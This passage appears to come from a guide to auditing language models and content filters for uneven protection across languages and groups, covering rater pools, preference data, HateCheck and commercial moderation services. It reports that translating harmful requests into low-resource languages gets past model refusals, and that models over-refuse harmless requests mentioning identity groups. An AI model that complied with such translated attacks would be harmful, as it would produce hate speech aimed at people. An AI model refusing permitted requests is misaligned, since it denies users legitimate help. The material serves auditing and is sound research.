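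In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) covered more languages but weaker models. They machine-translated 385 harmful requests into 17 languages, sorted these and English into four tiers by how much training data exists, and tested three small open models. With plain translation, Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled about 8% of requests in the top tier, which includes English and Spanish, and more than 70% in the bottom two. It fulfilled 100% of the requests in Yoruba.

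These rates are probably too high, because the researchers counted every coherent reply that was not a refusal as harmful compliance. Many of the Yoruba replies might have counted as deflections under Akinode and colleagues' scheme. The drop in refusals is more informative. Across all the rewordings the researchers tried, Llama refused 75% of requests in the second tier of languages, which includes Arabic and Korean, but only 31% in the third, which includes Hindi and Turkish. The other two models' refusal rates also fell sharply between these tiers.

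The researchers then looked at the models' internal activity to find out why. Earlier work had shown that refusal depends largely on whether one pattern of activity is strong enough. For third-tier languages, a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones based on the model's internal activity, but the signal was too weak to trigger refusal. For some of the lowest-resource languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu, even the difference between harmful and harmless requests faded.

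If this is right, a developer might only have to strengthen an existing link in Hindi, whereas in Yoruba the model would first have to learn the language well enough to recognise a harmful request. But all three models had only seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the explanation may not hold for much larger ones.

The amount of training data also doesn't reliably predict how safe a model will be in a particular language. Swahili had some of the worst results for two of the small models, at 95% and 96%, yet it was one of the safest African languages in *TukaBench*. Gaps can also appear in languages with plenty of data. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that Microsoft's Copilot blocked questions about elections most often in English and only 28% of the time in Dutch. The cause could have been a lack of data, a technical oversight, or an unclear decision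 by Microsoft.

### Running the language check

An auditor should start by asking the developer for a table, similar to the one Meta has to publish in Europe, of how many native speakers of each language wrote safety examples, rated replies or took part in red-teaming. A zero shows that nobody could have noticed a problem in that language. It does not prove that the model is unsafe, because some safety training carries over from one language to another.

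The test itself needs several versions of the harmful requests, because each comparison answers a different question.

| Comparison | What a gap would suggest |
|---|---|
| English original and a faithful translation | The language itself weakens refusals |
| English original and an English version with local targets | Safety training missed the local targets |
| Faithful translation and requests composed by native speakers | Translations miss how people really write |

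The last comparison is the hardest to find in published work. Even the new requests in *TukaBench* were first written in English. A native speaker of Amharic writing an attack on Tigrayans might use the metaphor of thorns in a forest, but a translator working from an American request about immigrants would not. A translated request about Muslims in Myanmar would probably use a neutral word, while the posts that Reuters found used a local slur.

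Requests written by native speakers give a less exact comparison, because their harmfulness varies from writer to writer. The auditor can reduce this variation by giving every writer the same brief, such as "ask for a leaflet calling for this group's expulsion", and having speakers of both languages rate how severe the requests are. The set should also include harmless requests that mention the same groups and slurs, to catch over-refusal.

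Dialects and scripts need their own rows. A model that does well in formal written Arabic may misread Palestinian Arabic, as Meta's reviewers probably did. Burmese requests should include text in Zawgyi if people still use it. The auditor should also include requests that mix a local language with English, since many people write this way. In *TukaBench*, mixing in English reduced deflections but did not consistently make models more likely to comply.

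At least three native speakers should grade every reply independently and record whether the model complied, refused or deflected. If the auditor uses a judge model to save money, native speakers should regrade a sample in each language, because a judge model that grades accurately in Swahili may not do so in Amharic.

These checks cost little. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.50 for each translated request and $0.20 for each graded reply. At those rates, translating 300 requests and having three people grade one model's replies would cost $330 per language. Native writers would charge more, and the auditor would need to warn everyone about the material and support them while they read it. Even so, the checks would cost far less than the year of work Facebook needed for a classifier.

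The third prediction was that protection falls where a language has few staff and tools. The cases of Myanmar and Ethiopia support it. Arabic and Hebrew complicate it, because Meta's Arabic classifier appears to have increased wrongful removals. Adding a tool can therefore lead to a different kind of error rather than better protection.

The prediction is right about many language models but not all. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek 3.2 complied with harmful requests more often in African languages than in English, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so less often overall. The gap has narrowed from one generation of GPT models to the next, at least on translated requests. Neither *TukaBench* nor *Minionese* covers Burmese or the models released in autumn 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

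The test of the prediction also needs correcting. The prediction would fail if the defence rate in Burmese matched the rate in English without more over-refusal, but a model that understood no Burmese could meet that condition. The auditor should also require Burmese to match English in the rates of explicit refusals and of useful answers to harmless requests.

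## Checking the raters and the preference data

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) surveyed 909 American social media users for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*. Among transgender people, 46% said that a site had taken down something they posted in the past year for reasons they disagreed with, compared with 26% of cisgender people. Conservatives also reported this more often (34%) than political moderates (25%). Black users did not report significantly more removed posts than white users, but 16% of them had lost a whole account, compared with 10% of white users.

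The rates alone don't show whether platforms treated all three groups unfairly, so the researchers read longer answers from 207 people in those groups to find out what the sites had removed. Of the 70 conservatives, 14 described posts that were clearly false, mostly about Covid-19. Others described hate speech, and one man had written that he hated LGBT people. Of the 66 transgender participants, 14 had lost posts, such as educational material about surgery, as "adult" content even though the site's rules allowed them. One said that a site had flagged videos of their cats as sexual. Black participants were more likely than the others to have lost posts about racism.

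A platform could equalise these removal rates by restoring false medical claims and leaving the surgery posts down. Somebody has to compare each post with the rule to find the unfair removals.

The research team categorized the posts from users' descriptions, without seeing the posts themselves. The researchers disclosed that they were all politically liberal and that none of them was Black. Readers can therefore take into account that a more conservative team might have categorized some of the "offensive" posts differently. Raters make the same kind of judgement about a language model's replies, usually without any such disclosure.

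### Ratings of African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, that crowd workers had labelled for hate speech and abuse. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to label it offensive or abusive. The correlations were 0.42 in one collection and 0.35 in the other, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

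Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. Among tweets that the workers had not marked as offensive, one classifier flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in English more typical of white users. It also passed 1% of offensive or hateful tweets in African American English as harmless, compared with 8% in English more typical of white users. Perspective, a toxicity tool from Google's parent company, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%.

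The correlation does not prove that the workers were wrong. The smaller collection came from a search for terms in a hate speech database, so it probably included many tweets in which Black users were saying those terms to friends. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which they gave groups of workers different instructions for rating the same tweets.

| Information given to raters | Said a tweet in African American English could offend someone | Said it offended them |
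|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet's dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The drop from 26.9% to 23.2% was not statistically significant, but the other drops were. One sentence of context therefore changed many of the labels. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and the experiment had no set of correct labels to compare against, so we can't tell from it which labels were right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and the researchers did not test whether Black workers would have needed the extra information.

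Reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, can have similar problems. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that they are biased against African American Language, another name for the dialect.

### Hiring the raters

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI said that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect. Its own raters at the time were most often white and American.

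The pool of raters had changed by the time OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about half of the 19 were Southeast Asian and about a third were white. Two were Black, none were Middle Eastern or Indigenous, and none were 65 or older. The published results do not cover religion, disability or sexual orientation.

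OpenAI chose these contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, with a rough cut-off of 75%. This is a sensible way to exclude careless people, but it would also have marked down a candidate for noticing an insult that the researchers had missed. OpenAI said it could not legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt comfortable identifying. It considered their answers but does not describe testing them.

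Some preference data doesn't come from hired raters. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) discusses a public dataset that infers preferences from the number of upvotes on Reddit comments, so anyone who votes is in effect a rater. ChatGPT's users can also rate its replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes this as a significant gain in diversity, because the users come from 193 countries. But the users who rate a reply are seldom the people it insults.

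### Instructing the raters

While collecting InstructGPT's training labels, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

The rating form had a box for replies that denigrate "a protected class". For borderline cases, the evaluation instructions told raters to ask themselves which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which puts the rater in the user's place. The instructions also told them to think about the people most affected in the real world, but a rater in a hurry will probably remember the simpler question.

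Anthropic gave its early raters even less guidance. For its public "helpful and harmless" data, released in 2022, crowd workers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, then chose the more harmful of two replies. The company left "harmful" undefined to get more varied results. As Gillespie and colleagues point out, the same people provoked the model and judged its replies, so attacks that didn't occur to them went unrated.

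For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read about 4,200 of the replies that these workers had preferred as less harmful. Only 12% refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 44% were harmful, and the workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse. A preferred reply in this data therefore isn't necessarily acceptable. The researchers labelled each conversation only once, so their percentages also depend on a single reader's judgement.

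### Nine raters against one

Suppose a user asks for a slogan for a march to make a region safer. Reply A is "Clear the thorns from our forest", and reply B is "A safer region for everyone". Nine of ten raters find A more vivid and see nothing wrong with it. The tenth is Ethiopian and recognises the metaphor that an activist used against Tigrayans in 2021.

If the developer asks whether A is harmful and takes a majority vote, the final dataset labels A "harmless" and doesn't show that anyone objected. If the developer also checks raters by how often they agree with their colleagues, the tenth rater may lose the job.

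Adding more raters of the same kind doesn't help. If 10% of available raters know the metaphor, one rater chosen at random will recognise it 10% of the time, but a majority of five will do so less than 1% of the time. Majority voting makes labels more reliable when most raters have the relevant knowledge, but it nearly eliminates knowledge that only a few have.

The developer next trains a reward model, which commonly gives each reply a score, r, and predicts that a rater will prefer reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The scores depend on which votes the developer keeps.

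- **All ten votes.** The reward model should predict a 90% preference for A, so A's score settles about 2.2 points above B's (the natural logarithm of 9).
- **Only the majority verdict.** The target becomes 100%, and training keeps pushing the scores apart until something else limits it.
- **Ten new votes from people who know the metaphor, nine of them for B.** The gap becomes −2.2, and the language model learns to avoid the slogan.

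Keeping the dissenting vote makes the reward model less confident, but the model still rewards the attack. The developer can only reverse this preference by asking different raters or giving more weight to the objection.

Small procedural choices can matter just as much. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's raters to mark ties, then dropped the tied comparisons from training. If the nine raters had thought the slogans equally good, training would have used only the tenth rater's preference for B.

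*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing improvised rater pools with panels that match the public, or weighting raters' preferences to match it. This would help a large group that a developer had left out, such as people over 65. But a group that makes up 1% of the public would get 1% of the votes, and Chen and Lee's simulations suggest that even larger minorities gain little when the mix of moderators merely matches the population.

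A rater who objects alone is sometimes wrong. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three reasons for disagreement: raters may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or people may hold different values. The remedies are better training, clearer rules and open discussion, respectively, but a majority vote handles all three the same way.

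The disagreement over the thorns metaphor doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The nine raters understood the task, and the rule against inciting hatred was clear, but they didn't know what the metaphor meant. They would probably have agreed with the tenth rater if someone had explained it. Sap and colleagues supplied this kind of missing information when they told workers about a tweet's dialect.

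### When the requests are lopsided

Preference data can teach uneven protection even if every rater judges every reply correctly. In Anthropic's public data, words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the part where workers tried to provoke harmful replies, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the part where they asked for help.

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models on this data. The model based on GPT-2 refused 92% of harmless requests that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for young people and 20% for older people. The researchers then removed every training example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. Refusals of harmless requests fell for almost all the groups, which suggests that the model had learned to treat the identity terms themselves as a reason to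 refuse.

On a standard test, removing the examples cut the GPT-2 model's refusals of harmless requests from 34% to 23%, but it also cut refusals of unsafe ones from 61% to 49%. Adding harmless requests about the same groups would be a better fix. These models are far weaker than current ones, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they probably counted some confused replies as refusals. Still, developers and researchers have used the data to train more than 200 models.

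### Datasets that keep the disagreement

Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item, too few to compare groups of raters. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), Google researchers had 123 Americans each rate the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. They aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white raters in each of three age groups. They published every rating with the rater's race, gender and age. They excluded 19 raters from their analysis for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

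The raters' majority verdict differed from that of Google's trust and safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". A majority vote can therefore miss a problem that specialists see, even when the group of raters is large and varied. However, the experts help to write the company's guidelines and may be stricter than the public. "Unsafe" also covered misinformation and product endorsements, so the 34% does not measure missed hate speech.

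*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) has scores from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, who talked with language models about subjects they chose and rated the replies. Each score is linked to a detailed but pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it. The participants all spoke English, and *PRISM-X* (2026), which builds on the data, acknowledges that they were disproportionately white and Western.

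Ratings do not always differ between the groups one might expect. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Ethnicity and political views made no significant difference to toxicity ratings, though they did affect ratings of how sensitive the replies were. Since all the prompts concerned gender, the study offers little evidence about how Black and white raters would judge racial insults.

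Women also disagreed with one another about toxicity as much as men disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, both groups scored 0.38. A developer therefore needs several raters from each group, because one woman on a panel cannot represent women in general.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on the ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote. Part of this gain may come from having more data, because a majority vote turns about three ratings into one. Even so, a developer has already paid for those ratings and loses nothing by keeping them.

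Oesterling and colleagues offer a way to use such records. Their software infers the rules a rater seems to follow, such as "unsafe if it mentions a weapon", from the items that rater marked unsafe. It predicted AI raters' labels with more than 80% accuracy. Applied to the DICES ratings, it revealed differences in safety priorities between demographic groups that a majority vote would have hidden.

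### AI raters

Developers now get many of their preference comparisons from language models instead of people. Most public studies of AI raters examine how they label hate speech, so the results are only indirect evidence about the feedback used to train commercial models.

These studies find differences by group. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimated how hateful a comment had to be before each AI rater labeled it hateful, then checked whether that threshold depended on the group being attacked. It did in 82 of the 126 combinations of rater and group. The same model can thus be more lenient about insults to one group than to another. The count doesn't show how large the differences are, because even a small difference can be statistically significant in a large enough sample.

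AI raters may also lean towards caution. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini relabelled texts that already had labels. It labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Training on labels like these would be more likely to cause over-refusal than under-refusal. The published results do not break the errors down by group, so the errors may be concentrated in texts about a few groups.

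The results are less stable outside English. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on labeling hate speech in Bangla and found widespread bias. Rewording the instructions slightly also changed the labels. Al Hasan and Biswas found that even in English, two AI judges agreed closely about over-refusal but often disagreed about which replies were harmful.

AI raters still have advantages. A large model has been trained on text covering more slurs, dialects and coded phrases than ten contractors are likely to know between them. A developer can attach the note about dialect to every item at almost no cost, and can test the AI rater on thousands of examples before using it, which nobody can do with a new employee.

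The main disadvantage is that copies of one model tend to miss the same things. If each of ten people independently has a 10% chance of recognising a coded attack, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If a model fails to recognise the code, running it ten times will probably produce the same wrong answer each time, and an auditor who searches the records for disputed items would miss the attack.

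Replacing human raters with language models can also remove the diversity that a dataset was meant to preserve. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) reworked and expanded the DICES prompts, then had three language models rate them instead of the original raters.

AI feedback will probably narrow gaps in protection that arise because raters don't know a well-documented way of speaking, such as African American English. It is less likely to help with new or local codes, or with languages the model reads badly. The model may also apply its own uneven thresholds to every comparison, whereas a biased contractor affects only some. These are guesses, because no study here compares two otherwise identical models, one trained on human feedback and one on AI feedback, and measures how well each protects different groups.

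### The data sheet

An auditor should ask the developer for a data sheet that records who the raters were, which groups the data covers, where raters disagreed, and what happened when members of each group relabelled a sample. The sheet below is for an invented developer with 80 raters. The last two columns come from the relabelling.

| Group | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Raters from the group | Attacks missed by original raters | Harmless replies marked harmful |
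|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 2,000 | 300 | 4 | 6% | 18% |
| Black people | 2,400 | 900 | 5 | 9% | 21% |
| Disabled people | 250 | 400 | Not recorded | 24% | 5% |
| Roma people | 12 | 3 | 0 | Too few to tell | Too few to tell |

The developer needs a different repair for each row. About 87% of the requests that mention Muslims are harmful, so the model may learn to refuse any request that contains the word, as the GPT-2 model apparently did. The raters missed a quarter of the attacks on disabled people, so the developer should correct those labels before collecting more. For Roma people, the developer has to collect data before it can measure anything.

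*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok, is a good model for the column on raters. It gives the age range, gender, ethnicity, employment and first language of its six raters, all of whom lived in Germany. Two were not native German speakers, which is useful to know because the comments were about immigrants. The study lists as a limitation that the raters' political views could have affected the labels.

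Rater background is sensitive information. A gay contractor in a country that criminalises homosexuality can't safely say so, and in a pool of 19 people a few traits can identify someone. The survey should be voluntary and separate from decisions about pay, and the developer should publish only totals. The developer can also test knowledge directly, for example by asking candidates to explain 20 phrases from a dialect. This test gives better evidence than asking whether they feel comfortable with the dialect, and it doesn't require anyone to state their race.

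For the relabelling, the auditor draws a random sample of comparisons for each group, including ones on which the original raters all agreed. When raters all miss coded language, they don't disagree, so a sample of disputed items would leave out the most important errors. The sample should include both attacks on the group and harmless messages in the group's own speech, because a rater can be too lenient with the attacks and too harsh with the harmless messages. At least five members of the group and five outsiders apply the same written rule without seeing the original labels.

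Where the two panels differ, experts who know both the rule and the dialect should decide. If the insiders disagree, the sheet should show the split. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.20 per graded reply. At that rate, five people could each relabel 300 comparisons for $300 in total, though specialists would cost more. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become transactional, so the developer should pay these people as experts and tell them what it changed as a result.

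Any AI rater should label the same sample. The auditor should change the group named in each item and, separately, reword the instructions to see whether either change alters the verdict. If the developer provides access to its reward model, the auditor can check whether the model scores a coded attack above a harmless alternative. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* adds a test focused on users, which places a short phrase about a demographic group before a request and checks whether the preferred reply changes. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares reward models with the opinions of demographic groups, using data that includes survey answers from 60 groups.

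The fourth prediction was that raters who do not share a group's speech mislabel it. The evidence from Twitter supports this, since workers judged African American English less harshly once they knew what it was. But Sap and colleagues did not compare raters from inside and outside the group, give them a detailed written rule, or check their answers against experts, so the prediction has not been fully tested. It is also too narrow, because raters can miss an attack written in standard language, as with the thorns, and men and women who speak the same way can differ about what is toxic.

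Outsiders can't run the test on the data behind current models. Anthropic's public preference data and OpenAI's survey of 19 contractors both date from 2022. Anthropic still buys preference labels through data work platforms, but an auditor can't tell from that who the workers are or how often they disagree. *Rejected Dialects* describes "limited visibility" into who labels most reward data. A developer could publish a sheet like the one above without releasing any conversations or naming any raters.

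## Checking the automated filters around a model

An early classifier from Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google's parent company, scored the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" as highly toxic. Jigsaw had trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's article discussion pages, after human raters labelled each comment toxic or not. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues traced the error to this training data, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

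About 9.6% of the comments in the test sample were toxic. If the same was true of the training comments, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). A classifier that treats the word as a sign of abuse would then be right more often than wrong on its training data, but it would wrongly flag a gay man introducing himself.

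The Jigsaw team repaired much of this by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, almost all harmless. For each affected word, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to the average for all comments. The classifier then did better on template sentences about different identities and about as well as before on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. The fix took little effort, but developers have to know which words need it. The GPT-2 model that refused harmless requests about African Americans seems to have learned the same shortcut years later.

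### On the training data, the request and the reply

A developer can use a filter on the training data, on the user's request or on the model's reply.

Before training, a developer may discard any text that a classifier scores as toxic. A classifier with the fault that Dixon and colleagues found would discard some gay people's ordinary posts along with the abuse, so the model would be trained on less of their writing. An auditor who tests only the finished model can't tell what the filter removed.

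A filter on requests acts before they reach the model. If the filter blocks a harmless question about Judaism, the user gets a refusal even if safety training taught the model to answer such questions well.

A filter on replies can block good answers in the same way, and it can also hide a gap in what the model learned. Suppose a model fulfils 20% of harmful requests about Christians and 5% of those about Muslims, and the filter catches 90% of the resulting attacks on Christians and 60% of those on Muslims. Users then receive harmful text in response to 2% of the requests about each group, so the product appears to protect both equally. If a business uses the same model with the filter switched off, as Google allowed with Gemini 1.5 Pro, its users see the 15-point gap.

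### HateCheck

A single accuracy score does not show what kind of mistake a filter makes. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* using functional testing, a software engineering method that checks one ability at a time. They chose 29 tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover hateful text, including threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings, and 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants".

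Most of the 3,728 short test cases come from templates that the researchers filled in for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five people checked each case's label. The researchers left out humour because the people they interviewed disagreed on when a joke is hateful.

The miniature version below uses invented scores. Each cell gives the share of cases that a filter got right.

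| Test | Correct decision | Muslims | Women | Disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Flag | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Insult without a slur | Flag | 92% | 71% | 64% |
| Quoting an insult to condemn it | Allow | 45% | 47% | 44% |
| Neutral statement about the group | Allow | 70% | 97% | 95% |

The column averages are 76%, 78% and 75%, so reporting accuracy by group would show almost no difference. But the filter misses over a third of the insults aimed at disabled people and wrongly flags nearly a third of neutral statements about Muslims. It handles quotation badly for every group, so that problem needs a fix that covers all of them.

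In a December 2020 test, Jigsaw's Perspective tool caught every direct threat but correctly allowed only 4% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die". It wrongly flagged most reclaimed slurs and most posts that quoted hate in order to condemn it. Its overall accuracy was about 80% for each of the seven groups tested. By contrast, a classifier that the researchers trained on a widely used collection of tweets was right in 35% of the cases about women and about 70% of the cases about each of the other groups.

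Passing a HateCheck test shows only that a filter lacks one particular weakness. The tests leave out context, tropes specific to one group, and combinations of traits. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. Native speakers wrote the cases, which number 36,582 according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). The suite omits reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent of the English examples. An auditor would have to write new cases for any language in which speakers reclaim slurs.

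### The same sentence about a different group

HateCheck is still useful for current models. In September 2026, Wang and Song had four general-purpose language models from Chinese companies classify its sentences (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). They averaged each model's accuracy on hateful and harmless cases, and all four scored above 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about the other groups. The gap for DeepSeek Flash was 4.4 points.

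The models' explanations suggest a reason for the gap. Hy4 described "I have so much disdain for these women" as strong personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech did not clearly narrow the gap, even though it lists sex as a protected characteristic. It also made Hy4 worse at protecting immigrants, because the definition doesn't list them. A group missing from the written rules can therefore lose protection a model would otherwise give it.

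Wang and Song also found a gap that was partly caused by the test itself. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with 3.6% or less for any other group. But 8 of those 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. An auditor should compare groups using sentences that exist for all of them, and report reclaimed slurs separately.

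### Audits of commercial services

Many businesses buy their filters from large technology companies. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. They used four collections of labelled text and compared results for eight groups. The table covers two of these collections: one of short posts with mostly explicit hate, and one that focuses on stereotypes and implicit hate, meaning attacks that avoid slurs and open insults.

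| Service | Harmless posts wrongly flagged (explicit collection) | Hateful posts missed (implicit collection) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 77% | 22% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 55% |

Google's service missed less implicit hate than the other services, largely because it flagged so many posts of every kind, including half of the harmless posts in the same collection. In another set of 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, it flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

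The services tended to over-flag text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They missed more of the attacks on disabled, Asian and Latino people, and often missed implicit attacks on LGBTQIA+ people. Both errors can affect the same group because the services rely heavily on identity words, so they flag a neutral sentence that contains "gay" but miss an attack that refers to its target only indirectly.

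To check this explanation, Hartmann and colleagues replaced words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Most minority words raised the hate score, but words for Latino people often lowered it, perhaps because the services' training data contained few attacks on them.

The researchers also read about 2,000 of the errors. Counter-speech, in which someone answers or condemns hate, made up 6–9% of the wrongly flagged texts, depending on the service, and reclaimed slurs made up as much as 10%. Implicit hate accounted for 19–28% of the missed attacks. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they depend on what the collections contained. Perspective had no reclaimed slurs among its sampled errors, but that does not mean it handled them well, since it had failed most of HateCheck's cases.

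Some of the mistakes probably came from the choice of cut-off, because services often ranked hateful texts above harmless ones more successfully than their final decisions suggested. Customers can usually choose a different cut-off, but Hartmann and colleagues found that only Perspective came with much guidance on choosing one.

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The average score for identical attacks on Christians ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 across the systems. OpenAI's filter appeared to flag any text that scored above 0.40, whatever the group. A fixed cut-off can still protect groups unequally. If the same insult scores 0.5 for one group and 0.3 for another, the filter will flag only the first. An auditor therefore needs the scores as well as the decisions.

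Attacks based on sexual orientation scored an average of 0.82 across all seven systems, compared with 0.58 for attacks based on social class and 0.56 for education. This supports the prediction that groups outside the usual lists get less protection. The evidence is weaker for the study's other unlisted groups, because they included anti-vaxxers and white nationalists, whom many people would not want a filter to protect.

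### Filters on a model's own writing

Most of these tests used social media posts or short artificial sentences. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) added longer creative text, including material about films and television, because people now use language models to write stories. They tested five services, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. For each group, they divided the rate at which a service wrongly flagged texts about that group by its rate for the whole collection. If a service wrongly flags 2% of all harmless texts and 5% of harmless texts about disability, the result is 2.5.

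For seven of the nine groups studied, services flagged harmless text about the group more often than average. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. Services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about LGBT people as sexual, and text about non-Christians as hateful or violent. An auditor who checks only a filter's hate speech category would miss many of these flags.

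The services wrongly flagged AI-generated text less often than traditional posts, but they may not do as well at catching attacks. *HateBench* (2025) reports that hate speech detectors had more trouble with hate written by newer language models, which have a larger vocabulary.

### Open guard models in 2026

Jigsaw is retiring Perspective, and platforms are replacing classifiers like it with guard models, which are language models trained to apply a written safety policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested several guard models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that some Black people, gay people or women have reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post.

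WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur as harmful. Its makers designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots, so isolated posts were an unusual test for it. Meta's Llama Guard 3 follows a public standard that forbids text which "demeans or dehumanizes" people for traits such as race. Friendly use of a reclaimed slur does neither, but the model still flagged many such posts. Nearly all the systems did worst on the slur that Black people have reclaimed, and their labels often matched the community's judgement less than chance would predict.

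Google's ShieldGemma is given its policy with each text it judges, so Chance and Chang could add a sentence saying that reclaimed language is allowed. Its results improved more than those of any other system. But its scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hateful ones. It had mostly become more lenient, with no clear improvement in telling the two apart. After a change like this, the auditor should rerun the hateful cases as well as the harmless ones.

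Outsiders have to do most of the checking, because filter makers publish little about how their products treat different groups. Jigsaw has been more open than most. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released ways to compare scores between groups and a large set of online comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identity. But a filter can perform better on its maker's own data than on other data. Jigsaw's filter, Perspective, ranked a random hateful text above a random harmless one 97% of the time on Jigsaw's comments, but only 70–83% of the time on the other three collections Hartmann and colleagues used.

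### The model behind the filter

A filter audit shows how the filter judges a text, but not how often the model would write that text. In one test by Al Hasan and Biswas, DeepSeek-R1-7B fulfilled 30% of harmful requests and Llama-3-8B fulfilled 0.3%. If a developer put the same reply filter around both models and it caught 80% of harmful replies, users would still receive harmful text for about 6% of such requests to DeepSeek and 0.06% of those to Llama. An audit of the filter would give the same result in both cases.

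Testing the filter also can't measure what the model refuses by itself. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts about Jewish people. A perfect filter would not prevent those refusals, because they come from the model.

The auditor should ask for a list of every filter, with its position, version, cut-off and the categories it blocks. The auditor should then test each filter on cases like HateCheck's, harmless text in each group's own speech, and some of the model's actual replies. The same requests should go to the complete product and to the model with its filters off, since a user may see the same apology whether the model or a filter blocked the answer. If the developer won't switch the filters off, it should at least provide logs of which part made each decision. Without either, the auditor can report how evenly the product protects people, but can't say whether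 that protection would last if a filter changed.

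## Testing the trained model group by group

In 2025, in its final update on BSR's review of Arabic and Hebrew moderation, Meta declined to track hate speech according to the group targeted. Outsiders therefore can't compare how many attacks on Muslims, Jews or disabled people Facebook misses. They can test a language model for uneven protection without the developer's help, by sending it harmful requests about each group and counting how often it refuses.

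### What changes when only the group changes

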